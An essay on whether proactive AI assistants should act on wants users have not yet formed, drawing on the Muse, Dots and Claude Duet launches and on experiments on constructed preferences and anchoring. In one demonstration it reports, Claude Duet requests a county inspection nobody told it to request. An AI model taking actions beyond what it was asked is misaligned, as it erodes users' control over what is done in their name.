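# Should an AI Assistant Act on Wants Its User Has Never Formed?

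## Wants that exist, wants that are unvoiced, and wants not yet formed

A proactive assistant is an AI system that starts work for a person without waiting for a request. It reads whatever the person has connected to it, usually mail, a calendar and some record of purchases. When it finds something useful to do, it suggests it, prepares it or does it. Three American companies released such assistants in autumn 2026. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September. Anthropic followed with Claude Duet on 21 October, at first through a waitlist for subscribers in the United States (Bonifacic, 2026, *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*).

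It is easy to approve of an assistant that catches a forgotten bill for a user who wants to pay on time. It is harder to decide whether an assistant should act on a want the user has not yet formed, and would form only if someone or something showed her the thing she might want. For people who build AI systems, this is a problem of alignment, which means making those systems do what the people they serve intend or value. Matchmakers and people buying surprise presents faced the same problem long before AI.

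### What the assistants read and what they do unasked

OpenAI calls each of its agents a dot. An agent is a program that uses other software to carry out a task over many steps. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. A dot starts with context from the user's ChatGPT memory, as OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains, and between conversations it searches the connected apps for ways to help. This search is read-only. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) retells OpenAI's story of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a shop lowers the price of a television by $300 within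 a few weeks of a user buying it. The dot finds the lower price, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request when the user agrees.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes an agent that makes unprompted suggestions and acts on details a person mentioned only once. It can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, or propose a menu for a dinner party. It asks before sending an email or buying anything. Most of what outsiders know about such controls comes from the companies themselves, so it helps a little that a reviewer tried this one. Eli Tan of The New York Times gave Muse access to bank accounts and Gmail and found that it would not make a purchase without checking first, according to the digest of reviews in The Week's *Muse* (2026).

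The demonstration on Anthropic's product page *Claude Duet* follows a café owner who is about to open a new location in Chicago. By morning, Duet has built a 41-item checklist from the owner's last two openings and filled in the county's health-permit form, leaving the $640 fee for the owner to approve. Once the owner approves the fee, Duet pays it and reports that it has asked the county for an inspection on 6 or 7 November, though nobody in the demonstration told it to request one.

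So the assistants already read, search, compare, draft and suggest without being asked, and they occasionally take small actions in the outside world. They mostly wait for approval before sending anything or spending money, but users can change what needs approval. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes users defining what a dot may do on its own. *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026) is a commentary by an investor who has tested both Muse and Dots. Siegler expects people to let certain tasks run automatically in the background and says many early adopters already do.

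### Mara and the choir

Mara, an invented user, moved to a new city a year ago, and most of her evenings are empty. She has been to two choral concerts since, and she plays recordings of choirs while she cooks. It has never occurred to her to sing. Her assistant, which has access to her mail, calendar and purchases, predicts that she would love a weekly choir that rehearses near her flat.

The assistant can say nothing, mention the choir, reserve a free trial place for her, or pay for a whole term.

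If the assistant says nothing, Mara loses nothing that she would notice. A mention takes a few seconds of her time and gives her a thought she did not have that morning. A reservation puts an appointment in her week that she must keep or cancel, and the choir holds a chair for her that someone else might have used. If the assistant pays, it spends her money, and an evening at home then feels like a waste. Muse would allow the mention but would stop for Mara's approval before emailing the choir or paying. But a product's current settings do not determine what an assistant ought to do, so all four options should be considered, whatever Mara agreed to during setup and however the assistant's maker earns its money.

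### Three kinds of want

Mara is also out of coffee, but she doesn't know it. She is in a meeting, thinking about a spreadsheet. She still wants coffee in the house, and this is a *standing want*, one that a person has even when she isn't thinking about it. If someone told her the tin was empty, she would go and buy some. An assistant that orders the coffee supplies the missing fact and saves her the trip, and hardly anyone would say it had created the want.

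Suppose instead that Mara has wished for years to sing with other people and has told no one, including the assistant. She now has an *unvoiced want*, one she is aware of but has not told the assistant about. She may have kept quiet because she thinks her voice is bad or because she considers the matter none of the software's business. She can want to sing and also want nobody to bring it up. A system may correctly infer the wish from her searches but have no information about why she kept it private.

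In the original story, Mara has no existing wish that the assistant could infer. Hers is an *unformed want*, meaning one that she does not have but would come to have under some specified conditions. The phrase is slightly awkward, since an unformed want is not a want, but it is useful because it names what the assistant is predicting.

The three kinds of want differ in how Mara would respond to a question about them. If someone asks whether she wants coffee in the house, she says yes at once. If she privately wishes to sing and someone asks whether she would like to, she may blush or deny it, but she knows the answer. If she has never thought of singing, she has to start thinking about it, and asking her inevitably gives her the idea.

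The distinction needed for these cases comes from the philosopher Robert Audi's work on belief. *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) separates a dispositional belief, which a person holds without currently thinking about it, from a disposition to believe, which is only a readiness to form a belief. Mara believes that her sister lives in Leeds, even while asleep, and retrieves that belief when the subject comes up. She has never considered whether her sister's street has fewer than ten thousand lampposts. If someone asked, she would agree immediately, but she would be forming the belief rather than recalling it, so Audi would count this as a disposition to believe.

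There are two reasons to distinguish Mara's belief that her sister lives in Leeds from her readiness to agree about the lampposts, even though she would answer both questions equally fast. First, a belief can explain what a person has already done. Mara bought a train ticket to Leeds because she believes her sister lives there, but her readiness to agree about the lampposts explains nothing in her life so far. Second, people are ready to agree to endless propositions like the one about the lampposts, and if each counted as a belief, everybody would believe infinitely many things.

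Both reasons carry over to desire. Mara's standing want for coffee explains why she buys a bag every fortnight, and it goes unsatisfied when the tin is empty. Her unformed want to sing has never moved her to do anything. If she never comes across a choir, none of her present wants goes unsatisfied as a result, although her life may still lack something good. The point about number is stronger for desire than for belief. Mara would come to want to sing under some conditions, and to want pottery or a sailing boat under others. With enough free spins on a gambling site, she might come to want to play every night. If each of these counted as something Mara wants, an assistant could justify almost anything by pointing to her wants.

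That is why the definition has to include the words "under some specified conditions". With the lampposts the conditions hardly matter, because the answer is so obvious that Mara will reach it however the subject comes up. With the choir they may matter a lot. She might warm to the idea if a colleague invited her and shrug at the same choir in a notification. She might feel nothing on hearing about it and be devoted to it after six rehearsals. "Mara would want to sing" is therefore an unfinished sentence. Someone has to add *if she heard about it*, or *if she went once*, or *if she went for a term*, and each ending makes a different prediction. (Psychologists speak of constructed preferences, ones that people put together at the moment of asking or choosing, and for some wants the wording of the question may be one of the conditions.)

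Some cases are borderline. Suppose Mara loved singing at school but has not thought about it for twenty years. She might still want to sing and recognize that want when the choir is mentioned, or she might have lost the want long ago and only remember having had it. She may not be able to tell which.

### What a "latent preference" is

Engineers who build prediction systems often use one term, *latent preference*, for all of this. It means whatever the system estimates about a person's tastes from data on what that person, and others like them, have done. The word "latent" is harmless in statistics, where it describes a quantity that nobody observes directly but that a model posits to explain what people do observe. In ordinary English, it also suggests that the thing already exists but hasn't been discovered. In that sense, saying that Mara has a latent preference for choral singing means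 that she already has the want, and the estimate doesn't support that claim.

A small invented calculation shows why. Imagine a system that has learned from past offers how often people accept a trial place at a choir. The chance that a person with data like Mara's says yes breaks down as follows:

P(yes) = P(already wants to sing) × P(yes, given that she already wants to) + P(does not yet want to) × P(yes, given that she does not yet want to)

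In one city, 60 percent of people with data like Mara's privately wish to sing, and all of them accept an offer to do so. A quarter of the other 40 percent also accept, for a total of 70 percent. In another city, only 10 percent have the wish, and all of them accept. Two thirds of the other 90 percent take to the idea when they hear it, so the total is again 70 percent. The system gives Mara the same score in both cities, even though most people who accept in the first already wished to sing and most who accept in the second did not.

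We can't work out from the acceptance rate how many wants were unvoiced and how many had not yet formed, but other data may help. A search for "choirs for adults who can't read music" would be good evidence that Mara already wants to join a choir. Her two concert tickets are evidence that she likes listening to choirs, which a person can do without wanting to join one.

The companies' own language also blurs these kinds of want. OpenAI advertises that dots find ways to help "before you ask", and Reynar quotes the company's line that finished work sometimes arrives "before you even think to ask". A person can fail to ask for something because she forgot, because she was shy, or because the wish did not exist. But nearly all of the examples concern standing wants. The tester wanted his fee before the dot found the missing invoice, people want their refunds, and the café owner certainly wanted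 the permit. Siegler's account of the benefit fits this too, since the agents mostly take on work that Siegler could do but puts off because it is so tedious, sometimes until it is too late.

The examples are less clear when the assistant makes suggestions. Someone who saves a recipe video may intend to cook the dish, or may just have enjoyed watching the video. An assistant that responds by suggesting a grocery list assumes the user plans to cook.

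### New means and new ends

Suppose Mara hears about the choir and wants to join. She may want to join for the company, which she has wanted ever since she moved. Her want for the choir is then new, but it serves an end she already had, and she would happily switch to a walking group nearer home if she learned that it offered just as much company. Or she may want the singing itself. In that case she would keep going even if the altos turned out to be unfriendly, and no walking group would do instead. She has acquired a new end, something she wants for its own sake and did not want before in any form.

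An unformed want can be a means to something the user already wants, or it can be a new end. If Mara would join a choir for company, the assistant can check its suggestion against her present want for company. Any mistake would then be about choirs, for instance not knowing that members sing for two hours and go straight home. If the choir would be a new end, Mara has no present want to check the suggestion against, so the assistant has only its forecast of what she will be like later.

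To judge whether a suggestion serves a want Mara already has, an assistant needs a want definite enough to exclude something. Wanting company, for example, excludes jigsaw puzzles at home. Wanting to enjoy her life is too broad, because singing and anything else she could ever come to like would count as a means to it. No end would then ever be new, and the assistant couldn't tell which suggestions her existing wants support.

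People can come to want a means for its own sake. John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that this can happen with money, which people first want for what it buys. Mara might join for the company and by spring be practising alone in the kitchen. An assistant trying to serve her existing want for company would then have helped create a new want.

The companies currently offer mostly new means of pursuing goals that users already have. Meta describes a person sharing a goal with Muse, which then draws up a plan and advances the work. But Meta also describes Muse as suggesting ideas, and these need not serve a goal the user already has.

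### The case for anticipation

The *case for anticipation* is the argument that an assistant should go further and act on wants its user has not formed. It has four premises.

1. Before the assistant does anything, there is a fact about what the user would want.
2. The assistant can know that fact.
3. Fulfilling the want would benefit the user.
4. Acting on it unasked respects the user's authority over their own life.

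The conclusion is that an aligned assistant should act on the wants it predicts.

The argument needs all of these. Without a fact about what Mara would want, there is nothing for the assistant to know. An assistant could also predict a want correctly and do harm by acting on it, as a barman can by serving another drink to a customer who he knows would want it. A neighbour who replants someone's garden while they are on holiday may improve it and still be intruding. "Act" could mean mentioning something, reserving it or paying for it, and a person might accept the argument for a mention but reject it for paying a term's fees.

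All four premises look like common sense when applied to coffee. The case for anticipation depends on their also being true of the choir, which seems reasonable at first sight.

When friends say "you'd love it" about a restaurant or a city, they think they are saying something true or false. A sugar cube is soluble before anyone drops it in tea. Similarly, Mara's ear, temperament and empty evenings already seem enough to settle how she would take to a choir, whether or not anyone mentions one. If she joined and loved it, she would quite likely say she had been missing it for years.

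The assistant could probably also know such a fact. People choose good presents for one another with much less evidence than a year of mail and purchases, and the assistant may have records of how a large number of similar people responded to similar offers. Mara usually knows more about her own wants than anyone else does, but she lacks that advantage here because she has never thought about this one.

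People are generally better off when they get what they want, and Mara's pleasure in singing would be good evidence that the choir was good for her. When an assistant waits for requests, people miss out on things they haven't thought to ask for, and those who already know what to ask for benefit most. Simo, in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, made a version of this point about Pulse, an earlier OpenAI feature meant to help people "even when you don't think – or know how – to ask". Siegler sees the same difficulty in ordinary users, who may feel so overwhelmed by being able to ask for anything that they don't ask at all.

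The premise about authority draws on how people treat those they trust. Few feel overruled when a husband or wife books a table without asking. Mara chose an assistant that acts unprompted, she can cancel the trial place, and being asked about every small matter would also be a burden. Acting on a predicted want also differs from paternalism, which overrides what people want in order to benefit them. A paternalist would enrol Mara because singing is healthy, whether or not she cared for it. The assistant would enrol her because it predicts that she would want to sing, given her tastes, and would otherwise leave her alone.

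## Experiments on whether preferences exist before people are asked

If Mara's readiness to love a choir is as settled as a sugar cube's solubility, the first premise of the case for anticipation holds, and what she would want doesn't depend on how anyone asks her. Psychologists and economists have tested something close to this premise for more than fifty years, mostly with bets, wine and unpleasant noises. They usually ask people for the same preference in two ways that should get the same answer. If the answers differ, at least one of them can't accurately report a preference the person already had.

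### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, two American psychologists, suspected that people attend to different things when they choose between bets than when they put a price on each. They ran one of their experiments on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, using chips worth 25 cents. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), gives a typical pair of bets:

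- The safer bet has an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot has a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

On average they pay the same:

Safer bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9 chips

Long shot: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 13.17 − 4.17 = 9 chips

Each player first chose which of the two bets to play, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it. Players chose the two bets about equally often, but 88 percent of them asked more for the long shot. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 percent asked more for the long shot, so they put a lower price on the bet they picked than on the one they turned down, which psychologists call a *preference reversal*.

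Students had already shown the same pattern as the casino players. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) tested 173 students with imaginary bets. When these students chose a safer bet, they priced the long shot higher about 83 percent of the time. They didn't seem indifferent between the bets, since two thirds of them never described a preference as slight. When Lichtenstein and Slovic then coached 14 students one at a time, paid them their real winnings and reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave a final one, the rate of these reversals fell to 56 percent.

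In an interview transcribed by Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose the safer bet over the long shot all three times. But he priced the safer bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his prices and his choices, he said he was.

Such a person can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose a woman prefers the safer bet but prices it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. A dealer sells her the long shot for 12 chips, lets her swap it for the safer bet, and buys that back for 8. She is now 4 chips poorer, and the dealer can start again. Some participants held to their answers so firmly that Lichtenstein and Slovic could have repeated these trades indefinitely.

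Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win, here 79 chips, and don't adjust it down far enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the chances of winning. One test of this replaced the money prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which people can't convert into a price as directly. Reversals fell from 41 percent to 24 percent.

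Preference reversals conflict with economic theory, which assumes that people choose what they most prefer. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They had economists run the sessions and added incentives, but the reversals persisted.

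Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. He opens with a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the research fits the third umpire best.

That may be right about these bets, but Lichtenstein and Slovic built them to be nearly equal in value. Even if there is no fact about which of two such bets a player prefers, she can still prefer either one to losing her wallet. The players in these studies also didn't need to construct a preference for winning over losing.

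### Prices that start from a random number

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) examines the same question in ordinary shopping. In one experiment, 55 business students looked at six products, including computer accessories, wine and chocolates. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price, so that 34 became $34, and said whether they would buy each product at that price. Then they named the most they would pay for each one. Some of these answers led to real purchases, under rules that gave the students a reason to answer honestly.

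The first number, which psychologists call an *anchor*, should have had no bearing on what the students would pay. Here are the average top prices for two of the products, with the class divided into fifths by social security number:

| Fifth of the class | Cordless trackball | Cordless keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest numbers | $8.64 | $16.09 |
| Second | $11.82 | $26.82 |
| Third | $13.45 | $29.27 |
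| Fourth | $21.18 | $34.55 |
| Highest numbers | $26.18 | $55.64 |

Students with the highest numbers offered about three times as much as those with the lowest. Yet over 95 percent of students valued the keyboard above the trackball. This pattern is called *coherent arbitrariness* because the level of the prices was largely an accident, but their order was sensible.

Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that a shopper begins with a range of acceptable prices. A student might have no settled view on whether an average bottle of wine is worth $5 or $30. If his number happens to be 25, he has to say whether he would pay $25, and perhaps he says yes. From then on, a better bottle must be worth more than $25, because he remembers his answer and wants to be consistent. Someone who saw only his later purchases would think he had known all along what wine was worth to him. A prediction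 system that learns from Mara's purchases is in the same position, because the record looks orderly and doesn't show which of her early choices were accidents.

The students may have known how much they liked wine and taken the number as a hint about its shop price. So Ariely and colleagues tested something with no shop price, a high-pitched scream through headphones. They played 132 people 30 seconds of it, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then stated, nine times, the least they would accept to hear sounds of various lengths. People who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40 cents on average, compared with about 60 for those who had considered 50 cents. Both groups sensibly wanted more for longer sounds. The gap did not close over the nine rounds, although by then everyone knew what the noise was like.

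In another of the experiments, students with high and low anchors ranked the noise about equally among annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. But anchors also affected choices that didn't involve money. When people had to trade the noise against a drink of vinegar and Gatorade, those whose first question mentioned one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, while those whose first question mentioned three minutes would put up with 162 seconds. People knew that the noise was unpleasant, but they seem to have lacked a rate of exchange, meaning how much of one thing they would take for another.

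### Paying for poetry, or being paid to sit through it

The way an activity is presented may affect even whether people consider it pleasant or unpleasant. Mark Twain's Tom Sawyer gets his friends to pay for a turn at his own chore of whitewashing a fence by treating it as a rare privilege. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) tried something similar on their students.

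In the first experiment, 146 students at Berkeley heard that their marketing professor, Ariely, would give a 15-minute reading from Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass*. Half considered whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if he paid them $2. Then all the students learned that the reading would be free, and said whether they wanted an email with the time and place. Thirty-five percent of those who had first thought about paying wanted the email, compared with 8 percent of those who had first thought about being paid.

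In a second experiment, at MIT, students set prices for readings of different lengths. Those who had started from the idea of paying offered more for six minutes than for one, and those who had started from the idea of being paid also demanded more for the longer reading. Both groups adjusted their prices sensibly for length, but they disagreed about whether the reading was good or bad.

The third experiment tested whether students had taken the first question as a clue to how good the reading would be. Ariely first read the class a minute of Whitman. Both questions were on the sheet, and the last digit of a student's social security number determined which one to answer, so students could see that the assignment was random. Even so, 49 percent of those who answered the question about paying would attend for free, against 9 percent of those who answered the question about being paid.

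These results bear directly on unformed wants. Few of the students can have had any prior wish to hear, or to avoid, a marketing professor reading Whitman. If the two groups were alike to begin with, and if the question about paying put nobody off, the figures from the third experiment divide the students into three groups:

- About 9 percent would have gone whichever question came first.
- About 51 percent would have stayed away whichever came first.
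- About 40 percent would have gone after one question and stayed away after the other.

For the first 60 percent, "would she want to go?" had an answer before anyone asked. For the other 40 percent, the answer depended on which question the professor chose to ask. The same calculation for the first experiment gives 8 percent who would go whichever question they were asked, 65 percent who would not go in either case, and 27 percent whose answer depended on the question.

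These numbers are rough, since the third experiment had only 81 students. Some of them may also have been bargaining, because the sheet said their answers would help the professor decide whether he needed to pay people. A student who had just thought about being paid might refuse to come for free even though she would like to hear the poems. Ariely and colleagues also asked who would come, not who would have enjoyed it. The framing may have changed the students' guesses about the evening without changing how much they would have liked it.

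The study also deliberately used an ambiguous experience, a poetry reading. Ariely and colleagues accept that some experiences are plainly good or plainly bad. But they think jobs, holidays and marriages may be even more open to arbitrary influence than the reading, because each mixes many pleasures and irritations that are hard to add up. A term in a choir is also a mixture, with singing in harmony, birthday cake, a cold church hall and an hour on one difficult page.

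### How well the anchoring results have held up

Other researchers have repeated the anchoring experiments often, with mixed results. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn’t Make a Summer*, ran the noise experiment again with 116 students in Bologna. Those who first considered 10 cents asked for 19.6 cents on average, and those who first considered 50 cents asked for 25.2. This 29 percent difference was about half the original one and small enough to be due to chance. It disappeared when they left the few very high answers uncapped, unlike the original study. They said that one small experiment could not settle the matter.

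The behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson thought even the doubt was misplaced. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013), a post on Data Colada, their blog about research methods, they argued that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones. Nearly half of the Bologna students' prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to pull them down. The effect of a sound's length was also smaller in Bologna, and the anchor's effect was about as large relative to it as in the original experiment.

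This reply shows that the replication was too imprecise to count as a failure, but it is weaker evidence that the original effect was as large as it looked. The original effect was 0.94 standard deviations of people's answers, and Simonsohn and colleagues themselves calculate that the Bologna data rule out effects much larger than 0.64.

Later evidence suggests that the effect is real but smaller than it first appeared. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021) combined 53 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.27 between the anchor and the price people gave, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original shopping experiment. At 0.27, the anchor accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in what people say they would pay, so most of the variation comes from other things, which may well include their tastes. Putting real money at stake made no clear difference.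 Results varied a good deal between studies, though, so the average is less useful than knowing when anchoring works and when it doesn't.

Anchoring most clearly fails to change people's prices when they can see that the number is arbitrary. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) had 316 people in Amsterdam roll a ten-sided die twice to make a price, then asked for the lowest price at which they would sell a bottle of wine. People with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and people with low rolls for €5.79, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers also reviewed earlier experiments with real payments and found no effect where the anchor was openly random. There was an effect where people could think the anchor was informative, and it was larger for unfamiliar things than for familiar ones.

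People may not see their social security number as random. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, cite a study in which a third of the participants in one experiment thought their number carried some information. But in their own experiments with 392 students, they found solid anchoring with both social security numbers and randomly generated numbers. Ioannidis and colleagues answer that the instructions never ruled out a link between the random number and the real price. Anchors also seem to have little effect when they are absurdly high or low, or on a different scale from the answer.

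If anchors work mainly when people believe them, many of the shopping results look like bad inference. A student who doesn't know what a keyboard is worth mistakes the anchor for a hint about its value, but his taste in keyboards may have existed all along. This explanation fits the wine results better than the noise results, because people had heard the noise before they priced it. It also doesn't explain the third poetry experiment. The students there knew that chance had assigned their question, and the size of the digit made no difference to their answers, as Ioannidis and colleagues would expect. But their answers still differed greatly depending on whether the question was about paying or being paid.

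For that reason the poetry study is more relevant to unformed wants than the rest of this work, but it has had far less scrutiny and comes from a single team. Data Colada has since published a post alleging fraud in the data of a different study Ariely co-wrote, on deadlines and procrastination. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) failed to reproduce that study's results. Neither concerns the poetry readings, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on the exact figure of 40 percent until another team has tried the experiment.

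For a system like Mara's assistant, the conditions in which anchoring works are uncomfortable ones. A choir is unfamiliar to her, and she has every reason to think that a suggestion from software that reads her mail is informative. (Ratings shown by recommender systems can pull people's own ratings towards them in much the same way.)

### Whether there is a taste underneath

Charles Plott later reconciled the awkward results with stable preferences in his *discovered preference hypothesis*, published in 1996. According to the hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but need practice to find out what they are. Their first choices are impulsive and badly informed. With repetition, feedback and something at stake, they learn what they want and choose more consistently. On this view, Mara already has a preference about choirs and would discover it after a few rehearsals.

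There is some evidence that preferences exist before people are asked. Slovic reports that two teams of economists eliminated preference reversals in the early 1990s by having people trade repeatedly, with feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But those penalties teach people to be consistent. A gambler who has lost money a few times by contradicting herself will stop doing it, though she may still have no idea which bet she prefers.

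A better test is whether people who start with different prices in mind end up at the same price. Ariely and colleagues had 53 students bid in small groups for the chance to earn money by listening to the noise. Some groups had first considered a payment of 10 cents and others a payment of a dollar. Over nine rounds the bids within each group drew closer together, as one would expect if people were learning. But the high-anchor and low-anchor groups stayed far apart, with average payments of 59 cents and 8 cents a sound. The students had learned from each other to bid around a price that depended on their group's arbitrary starting point. Plott could fairly say that nine rounds in 25 minutes is not much practice.

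Itamar Simonson, a marketing scholar known for influential work on how context affects choice, argued in 2008 that the idea of constructed preferences had gone too far. He thought that people make up some preferences on the spot but also have *inherent preferences*, which can lie dormant until they encounter something that suits them. The title of his article is about whether he will like a "medium" pillow. A woman who has never compared pillows may not know how firm she likes them, and a label could easily sway her in the shop. But some pillows will suit her neck better than others, and she will find out within a few nights. A product she has never encountered, or that nobody has invented yet, can therefore fit a taste she already has.

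In experiments that Simon (2008) ran with colleagues, people's preferences shifted while they were making up their minds and then returned to where they had been, after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Simon and colleagues take this as evidence that people construct preferences for the decision at hand. That seems right about the shift, but the return gives Simonson some unexpected support, because it suggests that people had something fairly stable to go back to. It would also mean that any enthusiasm Mara felt because of a cleverly worded notification could be gone before the first rehearsal.

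It is easy to claim after the fact that a preference was inherent. If Mara takes up singing and loves it, anyone can say that the taste was dormant in her, but they could say the same about pottery if she had joined a pottery class and loved that instead. To show that a taste was there beforehand, one would have to show that she would have ended up with it by another route too. That is plausible for the pillow, because her neck stays the same however the pillow is labelled. It is less clear for singing, since months of practice and a few new friends may do much to create the taste they appear to reveal.

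Other economists keep the idea of a true preference and treat reversals and anchors as errors that hide it. They try to work out what a person would choose with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, and count that as what the person really wants. Critics call this *preference purification*. It is a natural choice for an assistant's designers because it seems to offer an answer even when Mara's actual responses would depend on the wording.

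Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that the method assumes an inner rational agent, a perfectly consistent chooser inside a fallible psychology, whose preferences the economist can recover by stripping the psychology away. They see no reason in psychology to believe in such a chooser. Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. He knows what cake is and what it does to him, so he has no false belief to correct. Even with a perfect memory and unlimited intelligence, he would still have to decide how much a pleasant five minutes matters against a slightly healthier year. Better reasoning could settle this only if he already cared about one more than the other by some definite amount, and whether he does is what is in doubt.

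The objection is weaker when someone has made an identifiable mistake. Suppose Mara turns down the choir because she thinks it meets on Thursdays, when she works late, but it actually meets on Tuesdays. Correcting her doesn't require assuming an inner agent, and she may well say yes afterwards. Informed-desire theories of welfare rely on such corrections. But some of the poetry students would have gone after one question and stayed away after the other, even though they had heard a sample and knew how the questions worked. It is hard to name a fact they could have learned that would have shown which answer was mistaken.

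Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, whom Maniadis and colleagues list among the economists influenced by *Coherent Arbitrariness*, make a more modest proposal. They rank one option above another only if people never choose the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. Their method doesn't assume an inner agent and only compares what a person would do under different presentations. It gives no ranking when the presentations lead to different choices. This is an advantage when the question is whether there is a fact to predict, because sometimes there is none.

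### Which unformed wants have a fact to predict

In one sense the first premise is always true, since there is presumably a fact about what Mara would say if the assistant described the choir as a treat, and about what she would say if it called the choir a commitment. But the case for anticipation needs more than this. If her answers would differ, the assistant decides which want she ends up with by choosing the description, so it can't use that want to justify the choice. The premise holds in the sense the argument needs only if she would come to have the want in most of the ordinary ways she might learn of the choir, such as from a colleague, a poster or a plainly worded message.

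Many unformed wants pass this test. The safest are wants for a new means to a definite end the person already has. If Mara wants to see her sister in Leeds and a faster train starts running at a reasonable fare, she will want to take it however she hears about it. Bodily or sensory wants, such as for a particular pillow, often pass too, because a little experience corrects a bad first impression. Many comparisons pass as well. The students agreed that the keyboard was worth more than the trackball whatever number they started from, and Mara would surely prefer a choir ten minutes away to the same choir an hour away.

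Exact amounts tend to fail this test. There is probably no fact about whether a term of singing is worth £90 or £150 to someone who has never paid for one, though £5 would be a bargain and £2,000 out of the question. Wants for mixed experiences also fail when the good and bad parts nearly balance, because a small change in framing can then determine whether the person sees the experience as a pleasure or a chore.

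It is hardest to tell where new ends come from. If Mara came to love singing for its own sake, her ear and temperament might have made that inevitable, or it might have depended on who stood next to her on the first evening. None of these experiments lasted long enough to tell the two apart. The noise sessions took about 25 minutes, and nobody followed the poetry students to the reading.

So there may be no single answer for everyone with data like Mara's. Some would take to a choir however they came across it, and some never would. For both groups, there is a fact that an assistant could get right or wrong. For others, the answer would depend on how they were invited. If Mara is one of these, a better prediction system would not help, because she has no preference to predict until someone chooses how to ask her.

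## How well an unformed want can be predicted

Suppose Mara is one of the people who would take to a choir however they came across it. There is then a fact for her assistant to know, and according to the second premise of the case for anticipation, the assistant can know it. Whether that is true depends on how good such forecasts are and on what exactly the assistant is forecasting. (A forecast can also help to make itself true, for instance if Mara joins because the assistant seemed so sure. That is a separate problem from accuracy.)

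### Accepting, enjoying and endorsing

"Mara would want to sing" could mean that she would accept the choir if the assistant offered it, or that she would enjoy it once she was going. It could also mean that she would endorse the want, meaning that on reflection, and knowing the relevant facts, she would approve of wanting to sing and of how she came to want it.

Suppose the assistant predicts that Mara would want to join the choir. She might accept a trial place because she finds invitations hard to refuse, then dread Tuesdays by the third week. The assistant would have predicted her acceptance correctly but not her enjoyment. Or she might decline because she thinks she can't hold a tune, although the choir takes beginners and she would have loved it. In that case, the assistant would be wrong only about acceptance. She might also accept and love it, but the choir gives concerts on the weekends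 when she used to visit her sister in Leeds. A year later, she might enjoy the choir but not endorse her choice to join, because she thinks she has let something more important slide.

Companies can measure acceptance most easily, because a tap on a button records it at once. Enjoyment takes weeks to emerge, and someone has to ask about it or guess it from attendance. Endorsement is harder still. These differences affect what a system learns to suggest. Suppose that out of 100 people like Mara, 70 would accept a trial at a choir and 30 would enjoy it, while 40 would accept a trial pottery class and 35 would enjoy it. A system trained to get acceptances will offer the choir, even though more people would enjoy pottery.

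*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) comes fairly close to testing how well endorsement can be predicted. Its 30 participants judged either whether a character in a simple apple-picking game behaved respectfully or what a self-driving car should do in a moral dilemma. A language model first talked each person through their reasons and suggested considerations they might have missed. A model given a record of that conversation predicted the person's later judgments 9 to 12 percent more accurately than a model given only their plain feedback. But Mara's assistant could have such a conversation with her only by bringing up singing.

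### Past choices and written instructions

An assistant can learn about a user from what she says she wants or from what she has chosen before. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two in an online experiment from February to April 2026. The 267 participants, all US adults, chose between two lotteries 13 times. Each then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them, with real money at stake. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these to check the agents.

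The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. An agent that knew nothing about the participant predicted 65 percent of the new choices correctly. An agent that saw the written instructions got 71 percent right, and one that saw the participant's earlier choices got 74 percent. As few as two earlier choices, if informative, worked as well as the instructions.

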